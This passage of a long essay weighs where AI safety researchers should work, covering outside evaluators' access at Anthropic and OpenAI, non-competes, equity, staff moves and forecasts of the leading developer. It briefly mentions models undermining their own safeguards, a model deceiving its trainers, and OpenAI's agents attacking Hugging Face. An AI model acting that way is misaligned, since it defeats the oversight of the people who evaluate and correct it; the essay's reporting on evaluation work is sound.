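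Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and access to much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may publicly dispute the removals. Some other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

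OpenAI began a pilot a month later, with the four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
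- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as it explained in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

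Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and was glad that the programme existed at all, but judged that it did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. The pilots are only weeks old, and their reports will be better evidence of how much outsiders can learn than the terms are.

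### What stays inside a company

METR's team at Anthropic has about as much access as any outsider has had, but an inside researcher can still do things the team cannot. If a university group publishes a good way to catch a model deceiving its trainers, someone has to adapt it to the leading developer's code, test it on an unreleased model and persuade the people in charge of a training run to accept a delay. An evaluator with enough access could help with the testing and report the results, but the company's own staff decide whether to change the run.

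When Bowman's team tested OpenAI's models as outsiders in 2025, they faced limits that an OpenAI employee would not have, even though the company cooperated. They could test only public models, could not use any test that relied on a model's private reasoning text, and had to leave out o3-pro because their tools were not compatible with it.

Colleagues' trust is harder to share than code. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, had been its technical contact for two outside groups investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak and Mikita Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni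 wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator learns less when employees think talking could get them fired.

The value of *q* therefore depends on the kind of work. It may be high for a test or a monitoring method, but it is close to zero for an argument in a meeting about whether to postpone a release. Researchers who hope to do good mainly by influencing such decisions gain little from portability, so they need to think more seriously about who will lead.

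### Whether a leader adopts its rivals' work

Developers publicly respond to each other's safety work more often than they publicly adopt it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's tests had pointed to weaknesses OpenAI was mostly working on already. It credited GPT-5's improved handling of harmful requests partly to its own training technique. Anthropic's findings seem to have confirmed OpenAI's priorities without supplying the fix. They could still have helped OpenAI's safety staff win internal arguments that outsiders would not see.

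The evaluator pledges are a clearer case of copying. Altman matched Amodei's promise the same day, and two months later OpenAI had a weaker version in place. OpenAI presented this as part of its commitments under the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI was also under pressure after a string of incidents involving its agents. The example suggests that one developer can set a standard that its rivals feel they have to follow, but may follow only in part.

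A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested working on measures that make the product better as well as safer, such as catching jailbreaks. Learning from human feedback spread largely because it did both. But developers have their own reasons to invent such measures, so a safety researcher who works on them may add little. Measures that slow a company down or cost it money without benefiting customers are the hardest to transfer between developers, and there is no well-documented example of a leading developer adopting one from a rival without outside pressure.

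### What developers publish

Other developers can use a company's safety work only if the company shares it, and developers have become more secretive about their models. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and a breakdown of its training data in 2020. When it released GPT-4 three years later, it withheld both, citing competition and safety.

Nobody seems to have measured whether safety research in particular has become more secret. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies, including their own employer, do a significant fraction of the work on alignment tests internally and publish it after long delays or never. But with the open tools and the results of the 2025 exercise, developers shared things they had not shared before, and OpenAI departed from the usual practice when it released its perplexity figures in November 2026.

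The subjects that matter most may be the hardest to publish. Details of a model's training can be essential for judging how dangerous it is, but also valuable to a competitor. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic removed much of the best evidence from METR's study of its research speed for this reason. Researchers can still publish a finding without its evidence, but people at another company then have to take it on trust and cannot check whether it applies to their own models.

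How much an employer lets researchers publish can matter more than its chance of leading. Suppose a developer with a 45% chance of leading lets only 10% of a researcher's work reach others in usable form, while a developer with a 20% chance lets 60% reach them. By the earlier formula, the work is worth 0.505 at the first and 0.68 at the second, so the researcher should join the second.

Delay matters as well as secrecy. If a developer published a safety method six months late, the method could still protect most of the models that needed it in a five-year takeoff, but a three-month takeoff would already be over.

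## The case for waiting and moving to the leader later

Some of a safety researcher's work, such as influencing whether a company postpones a release, cannot affect another company unless the researcher moves there. Researchers who plan to move later accept this and try to stay free to leave until the leader is clear.

Waiting and moving to the leader later can work even if forecasts of who will lead are poor today, as long as they improve as automated AI research gets closer. Researchers who commit to one company now give up the chance to act on those better forecasts. In the meantime, a few years at another developer can produce papers, skills and a reputation that make it easier to get a job at the leader.

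### What waiting is worth

Waiting is most valuable when the leader is hardest to predict. Suppose developer A has a 60% chance of leading and developer B has 40%, and that a researcher's work is worth 1 at the leader and nothing elsewhere. Joining A and staying there is worth 0.60 on average. If the researcher could see who had won before any important decision and could move instantly, the work would be worth 1, so being able to wait would be worth 0.40, or 1 minus the favourite's chance of leading. It would be worth only 0.10 if A were a 90% favourite, and 0.55 with four developers at 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%.

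Real evidence will be imperfect, and moving takes time. Suppose that at the start of the critical period the evidence points to the right developer 80% of the time. The researcher starts at A and moves to B if the evidence favours B. The chance that A leads and the researcher stays is 48%, and the chance that B leads and the researcher moves is 32%. In the other 20% of cases the researcher ends up at the wrong company. If moving uses up a fraction *m* of the critical period, the plan is worth 0.48 + 0.32(1 − *m*), which beats staying at A as long as *m* is below 0.625.

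### How long a move takes

Waiting to move works only if researchers can complete the move after the leader becomes clear and before it makes its key decisions. In that time they must get a job offer, wait out any non-compete and learn the new company's systems.

As a rough illustration, getting an offer might take two months and becoming useful another three, for a total of five. Most people resign only after they have an offer, so a six-month non-compete would raise the total to 11 months and a year-long one to 17. The table shows what the plan is worth in the two-developer example, where staying at A is worth 0.60.

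| Length of move | 3-month critical period | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 11 months | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 17 months | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The researcher should not move when the value is below 0.60, because false alarms do more harm than a late arrival does good. If the critical period lasts three months, even the quickest move is too slow. If it lasts two years, moving is worthwhile without a non-compete or with a six-month one, but not with a year-long one. These figures rest on the assumption that every month of the critical period matters equally. If the most important decisions come early, moving is worth less.

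Evidence that arrives before the critical period would give a researcher more time to move, but the record of who has led so far has been a poor guide. The median lead on Epoch's index lasted about 12 weeks, while a move takes five months. A researcher already established at OpenAI when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 might apply to the new leader after every lead change and accept the offer two months later if that company was still ahead. This researcher would never leave for Google, whose two leads each ended within weeks. The researcher would join Anthropic in August 2024, see it lose the lead the next month, return to OpenAI in November, and become useful there again in February 2025. In August 2026 the researcher would leave for Anthropic again, less than a month before GPT-6 Astra took the lead.

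By then the researcher has done useful work at the leading developer on 68% of days, compared with 80% for a colleague who never left OpenAI. The researcher has moved to Anthropic twice but has done no useful work there while Anthropic led.

A researcher who started at Anthropic in March 2023 would have gained much more from moving. They would have worked at the leader on 17% of days by staying, 56% by following every lead change, and 68% by moving once to OpenAI and staying there. Moving helped when one developer stayed ahead for a long time, but following each later change reduced the gain.

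It is hard to tell during a lead whether it will last. A researcher could wait until a developer had led for six months, which would have ruled out every lead that Anthropic or Google had up to September 2026. But if the move then took five months, the researcher would become useful 11 months after the lead began, and only GPT-4's lead lasted that long. Waiting for better evidence about who leads therefore uses up time that the researcher may need for the move. Planning to move later makes most sense for people who expect a future lead to outlast all the earlier ones.

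### Non-competes in California and Britain

How long a move takes depends heavily on where the researcher works. According to the National Law Review, California has since at least 1941 treated contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, trade or business as void, with limited exceptions. Section 16600.5 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*, added in 2023, makes such contracts unenforceable wherever and whenever they were signed. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so their staff there can generally leave for a rival without a waiting period, though they still have to leave behind code, unpublished results and other trade secrets.

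Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the rules on non-competes are different. In 2025 TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* described reports that DeepMind was using non-competes to stop staff, especially those on key projects such as Gemini, from joining rivals for months. Some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave, during which they could not take another job. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked. Over a similar period, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from second to 61st on Epoch's index, so a researcher returning from garden leave would have a lot to catch up on.

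These reports do not show how many safety researchers have such terms. Anyone joining DeepMind can ask about them before signing, and may be able to choose where to work. Members of the Bay Area safety team that Xu recommended in 2024 should be able to move much faster than colleagues in London because they work in California.

British law does not limit how long a non-compete can last or require employers to pay former employees while it applies (Mondaq, *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*, 2026), although courts can refuse to enforce terms they find unreasonable. In 2023 the government planned a three-month cap but never introduced it. A three-month cap would shorten the longest move in the table from 17 months to eight.

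Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised in October 2026 to restrict non-competes. According to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government intends its reforms to cover the whole economy and will set out a detailed position in early 2027. It has not yet chosen between a ban, a cap and a salary threshold. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, favours banning non-competes for workers below a certain salary and limiting their length for those above it. DeepMind researchers would probably earn too much for the ban to cover them, so the length limit would matter more to them.

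Employers could get around a ban on non-competes by keeping people on longer notice. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, argues that firms would make more use of garden leave. A researcher would still be paid during the leave, but the leader would keep making decisions in the meantime.

### Shares and exit terms

Unvested shares can keep a researcher at a company as effectively as a contract. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which normally vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Traditionally, none vest during an initial period called the cliff. OpenAI shortened its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. OpenAI wanted new staff to take risks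 without worrying that they would be dismissed before they received any shares, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. The change also helps people who may want to move, since someone who leaves after four months now loses only the shares that have not vested, rather than all of them.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and threatened in its exit documents to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After press reports, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Such terms are especially harmful to safety researchers, who may need to warn the public about the company they have left.

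Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* relays an estimate that about 5,100 of its roughly 5,300 employees hold shares worth more than $1 million, and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million. According to Antenna 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, Andrew Benson, whose company produced the estimate, told CNN that people had been reluctant to leave because they knew how much they would miss out on. He also said that joining early had mattered more to an employee's wealth than seniority. Researchers who wait until the leader is clear should therefore expect to get fewer shares, at a higher price, than colleagues who joined earlier.

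Anthropic's listing could make it easier for its researchers to leave. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most will have to schedule sales in advance, in many cases by at least 60 days. Many could afford a long unpaid gap between jobs. But they also have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, which could make them slower to accept that a rival was ahead. It is too early to know whether many will leave, a question Palazzolo raised on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

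### Where people have moved

Technical staff often move between AI developers. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyses employment records, found that 80% of people hired by Anthropic were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance with DeepMind because DeepMind's staff was larger and had served longer. Its retention figures come from LinkedIn profiles, which can be incomplete or wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that rivals were trying to keep their best researchers with very high pay and strict non-competes.

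SignalFire's study covered 2023 and 2024. From GPT-4's release to the end of that period, OpenAI led Epoch's index more than 80% of the time, so engineers were mostly moving away from the leader. SignalFire credited Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gives researchers and Claude's popularity among programmers, reasons that have little to do with who will lead.

SignalFire (2026) did not update the figures for moves between developers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the newest ones, from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta has never led Epoch's index, yet more of them went there than to OpenAI, which led for most of that year. Current and former DeepMind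 staff told Nolan that people left because of rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the race. The last reason suggests that some of those who left pay attention to who is ahead.

Zeki also compared hires with departures. The growth rates in the next table are Zeki's, and the last column follows from them by arithmetic.

| Developer | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Staff there less than a year, at that growth |
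|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | at least 60% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | at least 49% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | at least 21% |

None of these figures separates safety researchers from other technical staff. The evidence on safety researchers is a handful of well-known cases, which lean towards Anthropic.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 as the team was breaking up and announced about two weeks later that he was joining Anthropic. He said his new team would continue the Superalignment team's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Collin Burns, the first author of one of the Superalignment team's main papers, also moved to Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return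 to hands-on technical work. He left after about six months.

In March 2025 Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic to continue the same research. He said he would try it for a year, and gave disagreements over publishing as one reason for leaving DeepMind. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, joined Leike's team at Anthropic in January 2026. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for preparing for the dangers of its most capable models.

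Several of these people kept working on the same subject after changing employer, so specialised safety skills do transfer, at least for established researchers. Leike's case also suggests that two months is a cautious estimate of how long a well-known person needs to find a job. These moves are good evidence that moving is practical, but weak evidence that researchers move to follow the leader. Most of these people gave other reasons, such as research freedom, a change of role, or disagreement with their old employer. Leike left OpenAI while it led Epoch's index, and although Schulman joined the developer that led at the time, he did not give that as a reason.

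Whole teams seem to move less often than individuals. The best-known case among safety researchers is the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Nolan reports a similar move outside safety, in which John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026 and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, has seen more people than usual leave to start companies and bring friends with them. A group that moves together keeps its working relationships, so it should need less than three months to become useful. But to follow a new leader quickly, the group would need several offers from the same company at once.

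### Arriving late

A researcher who plans to move later assumes that the leader will still be hiring. During the critical period, a developer whose models do much of its research may need fewer new people, and it will have more secrets to protect. Hiring can also shrink long before then. SignalFire's 2026 report found that 12 large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, but only 11% fewer engineers. These are not AI developers, but the difference suggests that it is better to wait in a job that gives experience, preferably at another developer. A student who puts off entering the field until the leader is clear may find that it hires only people with years of experience.

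The leader may also be hard to identify. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected developers to keep their best research systems to themselves. If they do, released models would become a worse guide to who is ahead, just when waiting was supposed to provide better evidence, and an employee of one developer might know little more about the others than the public does. It would then take longer to see who leads, possibly until after the leader had made its key decisions.

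Newcomers also have little authority. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines safety staff with so little political capital that their best hope is to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. A recent hire has even less, and would be unlikely to be chosen for the small trusted group that might run automated research. Spending two years at the company before the critical period could matter more than making a better guess about which company to join.

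This objection is weaker for senior people. Scandinaro started at OpenAI as the head of a function, and Leike had a team at Anthropic from the start. The objection is also weaker at fast-growing companies. At Anthropic's recent growth rate, most research and engineering staff have been there less than a year, so after eighteen months a new hire would have been there longer than most colleagues. A junior researcher joining DeepMind would have many more long-serving colleagues to persuade.

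Moving late also works better when only a few people do it. If 200 safety researchers had this plan, they would all apply to the leader within weeks of each other and leave its rivals without safety staff. That might be acceptable if a fast takeoff had made the rivals irrelevant, but in a slow takeoff some of them could still cause a catastrophe.

### An agreement between developers

Developers could solve some of these problems by agreeing in advance to admit each other's safety staff if one of them pulled clearly ahead. They would prepare contracts, security checks and confidentiality terms beforehand, so staff would not need job offers or have to wait out non-competes. If learning the leader's systems still took three months, the plan in the two-developer example would be worth 0.72 in a one-year critical period, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary five-month move and 0.51 for one with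 a six-month non-compete. Teams could also move together, into a role the leader had already accepted.

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a related promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, which would leave time for even a 17-month move. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project's values qualified, and the charter does not oblige that project to let anybody in. The promise also wouldn't apply in the case that worries Shlegeris most, where a careless company leads.

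One reader of Shlegeris's post found it very hard to imagine a developer yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible, and perhaps even to one it considered responsible, partly because no company can be sure how far ahead another is. The reader suggested finding ways for developers to prove a lead without revealing how they got it, together with enforceable promises to yield once a rival had proved one. An agreement to admit safety staff would need the same kind of proof. METR already has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so evaluators like them could perhaps confirm a lead without publishing the details. Reuters reported a proposal to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would make that harder.

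The leader would have the least reason to sign an agreement that let its rivals' employees see its most valuable systems. Developers would be easiest to persuade while each still thought it might come second. Competition authorities may also object to rivals making agreements about staff, even for safety, so the companies would probably want a government's approval first. Such an agreement would take far longer to negotiate than one researcher's move, and it has to be in place before anyone knows who will benefit.

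## Can the eventual leader be forecast?

The examples so far all used invented probabilities that a developer will lead. A researcher choosing an employer needs real estimates, and could base them on past leadership, current computing power, expert opinion, or prediction market prices.

### Past leadership

The simplest forecast is that today's leader will still lead in a year. A cruder one is that OpenAI will always lead, regardless of who leads today. The table shows how both perform on Epoch's index at half-year intervals.

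| Date | Leader | "Same as a year earlier" | "Always OpenAI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2023 | OpenAI | n/a | n/a |
| 1 January 2024 | OpenAI | n/a | n/a |
| 1 July 2024 | Anthropic | wrong | wrong |
| 1 January 2025 | OpenAI | right | right |
| 1 July 2025 | OpenAI | wrong | right |
| 1 January 2026 | OpenAI | right | right |
| 1 July 2026 | Anthropic | wrong | wrong |

The first rule is right on two of the five dates and the second on three. Random guesses among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would get at least two right 54% of the time and at least three right 21% of the time, so five dates are too few to tell whether either rule does better than chance.

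The dates also happen to make both rules look worse, because two of Anthropic's three spells in the lead fell in summer. The last spell is also doubtful because US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after announcing it, and the model came back only on 1 July 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The top model on the index was therefore off the market for most of June, which no forecast based on past leadership or computing power would have allowed for.

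Both rules score better when checked every day instead of every half-year. From 14 March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, to 3 September 2026, "same as a year earlier" was right on 60% of days and "always OpenAI" on 74%. The sample is still small, because those 903 days include at most nine changes of leader. "Same as a year earlier" was right only when it predicted OpenAI. It predicted Anthropic or Google on 139 days, and OpenAI led on 130 of them.

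"Always OpenAI" looks good partly because we know how things turned out, and partly because Epoch's index effectively begins with GPT-4, when OpenAI was unusually far ahead. OpenAI would have been a reasonable choice in March 2023, when it had just released GPT-4. But the same reasoning in the spring of 2016 would have favoured DeepMind, and Google had led the index on only 39 days by September 2026. Backing the current leader would therefore have worked in 2023 but not in 2016.

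There is little data for testing three-year forecasts. Only 173 days, all in 2026, fall at least three years after GPT-4's release and before GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI led on the same dates in 2023 and on 87 of the 173 days in 2026.

### How long a big lead lasts

A big lead might predict the eventual leader better than a narrow one. The next table compares the best released models of Anthropic and Google with OpenAI's best, using scores from Epoch AI.

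| Date | Anthropic against OpenAI | Google against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 5.1 points behind | 9.3 behind |
| 1 July 2024 | 1.2 ahead | 1.6 behind |
| 1 January 2025 | 8.4 behind | 7.5 behind |
| 1 July 2025 | 4.5 behind | 1.7 behind |
| 1 January 2026 | 5.1 behind | 2.0 behind |
| 1 July 2026 | 0.8 ahead | 7.1 behind |

At the start of 2024 Anthropic was 5.1 points behind the leader. Non-reasoning models were then improving by about six points a year, so the gap amounted to some ten months of progress, but Anthropic took the lead two months later. At the start of 2025 OpenAI was 7.5 points ahead of its nearest rival, or about half a year of progress at the newer rate of 14 points a year, but Google passed it on 31 March.

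These gaps typically changed by about four points over a year, in either direction. If future changes follow a bell curve with that spread, Anthropic, which was 4.5 points behind OpenAI on 3 September 2026, would have about a 14% chance of being ahead a year later. Google, which was 9.9 points behind, would have about a 1% chance.

The figure for Google already looks much too low. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Google seventh among developers on its index, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai as well as the two leaders. Within a month Google was first on Arena, and in November, PYMNTS reported, Anthropic needed a new model to pass Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. Neither ranking is Epoch's index, but these results are so close to the outcome the method gave a 1% chance that the method is far too confident. It uses only the gap between released models,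 so it could not account for Google's next model, which was weeks away.

### Computing power

There is a good argument that the developer with the most computing power will lead. More chips let a company train bigger models and try more ideas at once. When AI systems do the research, more chips will also let the company run more of them, so computing power may matter more in that critical period than it has so far.

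*Hot take*, a forum post from May 2024, relies heavily on this argument. A commenter objected that if raw computing power decided the race, Google should always have been ahead of OpenAI, even with Microsoft backing OpenAI. The writer later maintained that new algorithms bring at best marginal gains compared with more computing power. Four months after the post, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which depended on a new training method and produced the largest jump of any lead change in Epoch's September 2026 data.

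The biggest training runs have not reliably produced the leading model. As of September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate of training computation was for xAI's Grok 4, which scored 146.9 on the index. OpenAI's o3-pro, which was already on sale, scored 147.5, although an older edition of the index may have had Grok 4 in front for a few weeks. GPT-5 led the index but probably used less training computation than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had scored 137.6, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

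Grok 4 doesn't clearly refute the theory, though. Large chip purchases helped xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, get within a point of first place in about two years. Computing power seems to help a company reach the leading group, but it seems much less useful for predicting which company in that group will be first.

Comparisons between developers also need to separate the computing power a company owns from the share its AI developer gets. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. According to Epoch, Google holds about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total. A separate Epoch analysis estimates, as its best guess, that Google DeepMind gets slightly under half of that, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising the same analysis,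 gives OpenAI about 1.7 million, an estimate based on the power capacity of its data centres. The table combines these figures with the staff growth rates from Zeki and the best scores in Epoch's September data.

| Developer | Computing power used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main source of it | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Best score on Epoch's index, 1 September 2026 |
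|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | a little over 2 million | Google's own | 27% | 157.1 |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 97% | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | under about 2.3 million, together with xAI | Amazon, Google | 152% | 162.5 |
| xAI | see Anthropic | mostly its own | n/a | 156.2 |
| Meta | part of Meta's fleet, and some rented | Meta's own | n/a | 155.2 |

If these estimates are about right, DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI nevertheless led the index from then until June. The comparison is rough because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimates count all the computing power a developer uses, including what it needs to serve customers. A company could easily have more chips than a rival but fewer for research.

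Staff numbers don't predict the leader any better, at least for now. Anthropic's research and engineering staff are growing fastest, and Anthropic led in the summer of 2026. But people like to join companies that are doing well, so growth may follow success as much as cause it. Anthropic was already ahead of DeepMind in the competition for engineers in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI usually led.

A developer's computing power can also grow after it succeeds. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. If OpenAI now spends twice as much as Anthropic, Anthropic would catch up in about 2.4 years at those rates, because the ratio of OpenAI's spending to Anthropic's would shrink by a quarter each year.

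The same source estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs, the chips Google designs, equivalent to 2 million H100s in that quarter. That is more than OpenAI's entire estimated supply nine months earlier, so a ranking of developers by computing power can soon be out of date.

Even an accurate forecast of computing power might not show which developer will lead. *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the two or three largest developers will each have 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power by December 2027. A researcher who accepts this projection could narrow the field to a few companies but would have little basis for choosing between them.

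### Predictions by informed people

In 2018 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently left its board, emailed his former colleagues that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI later published the email. If we ignore the condition, the forecast was badly wrong, because OpenAI released GPT-3 within two years. The logarithmic scoring rule, one of the standard ways to grade forecasts, gives an infinitely bad score to a 0% forecast of something that happens.

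The email is much more defensible because it was conditional. According to a commenter on *Hot take*, Musk's position that year was that OpenAI should raise billions of dollars a year or shut down. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which was arguably the dramatic change he had in mind. The email was right that OpenAI needed far more money, but it would still have misled anyone choosing an employer, because it didn't estimate the chance that OpenAI would get the money, which is what they most needed to know.

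*Hot take* similarly predicted that Anthropic would "lose relevance" because it would probably never have as much computing power as DeepMind or OpenAI, and noted that investors valued Anthropic at about a fifth as much as OpenAI. About a month after the post, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Anthropic the lead on Epoch's index, and Anthropic has led it again since. The prediction was wrong, though the premise about computing power may still be correct, at least compared with OpenAI.

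Mark Xu's 2024 remarks about Google's many computers and Anthropic's rented ones were more careful. He called it only plausible that DeepMind would make the smartest models, a claim that is hard to prove wrong. Over the next two years, Google led Epoch's index for 39 days and led Arena for longer, and no supplier cut Anthropic off. The danger Xu described still exists, since Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and from Google, a direct rival. The Epoch data Xu cited counted the chips each company owned, but Epoch AI notes that owners rent out much of their capacity, including to Anthropic, so some of the computers counted as Google's were available to Anthropic.

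All three predictions were based on resources, and all three understated the chance that the poorer company would find more. Three predictions are a tiny sample, and people remember bad predictions by famous people better than dull accurate ones. But these three are still some reason to discount any forecast that assumes a company's current budget will hold it back for years.

A larger group of forecasters did better. Volunteers on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, estimated each company's chance of being first on Arena's text ranking on 13 November 2026. Google was first, and the crowd's January forecast in *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) had given it 41%, ahead of OpenAI at 20%, xAI at 14%, Anthropic at 13%, a Chinese organisation at 10% and any other organisation at 2%.

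The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. The crowd's forecast scores 0.44, against 0.83 for giving all six options the same chance. That score depends partly on the closing date, because the crowd gave Anthropic only 13%, and Anthropic led Arena at the end of February and again from late August until the end of September. The forecast had also moved 12 points away from Google in the previous month, so it was noticeably different in December.

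### Prediction markets

Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract trading at 67 cents implies a probability of about 67%. Polymarket runs a monthly question about which company has the best AI model, and settles it with Arena's text ranking. According to the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, the winner is the company whose model has the highest score at noon Eastern Time on the last day of the month. Alphabetical order breaks ties, so Google would beat xAI. Most of these questions use scores calculated without "style control", a setting that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

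The contracts forecast what Arena's voters will prefer on one day, without correcting for their preference for answers that look good. They are much weaker evidence of which developer is closest to automating AI research.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, press reports described traders sharply cutting OpenAI's odds for the month while the company was still presenting the model. Given what the contract measured, the traders may well have been right. According to Good Judgment Open, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on Arena on 10 November, three months later. On Epoch's index, however, GPT-5 was about four points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more than three months of progress. A researcher who took the drop in odds as evidence about which developer had the most capable model would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

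The next table compares dated forecasts with the results, as far as they are known.

| Forecast | Made | For | Favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | January 2026 | 13 November 2026 | Google, 41% | Google |
| Polymarket, June question | 4 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic, 80% | almost certainly Anthropic |
| Polymarket, October question | by 13 October 2026 | 31 October 2026 | Google, 70% | Google |
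| Polymarket, end of year | June 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, 67% | open; Google led in late November |
| Kalshi, best coding model | August 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, about 60% | open |

The June result is inferred from later Arena scores, which change little once a model has enough votes. In early September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, still scored higher than every other company's models. 商傳媒 reported the October prices as 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and under 1% for OpenAI. Meta's price had risen from 1.5% after it released its Muse Wonder models.

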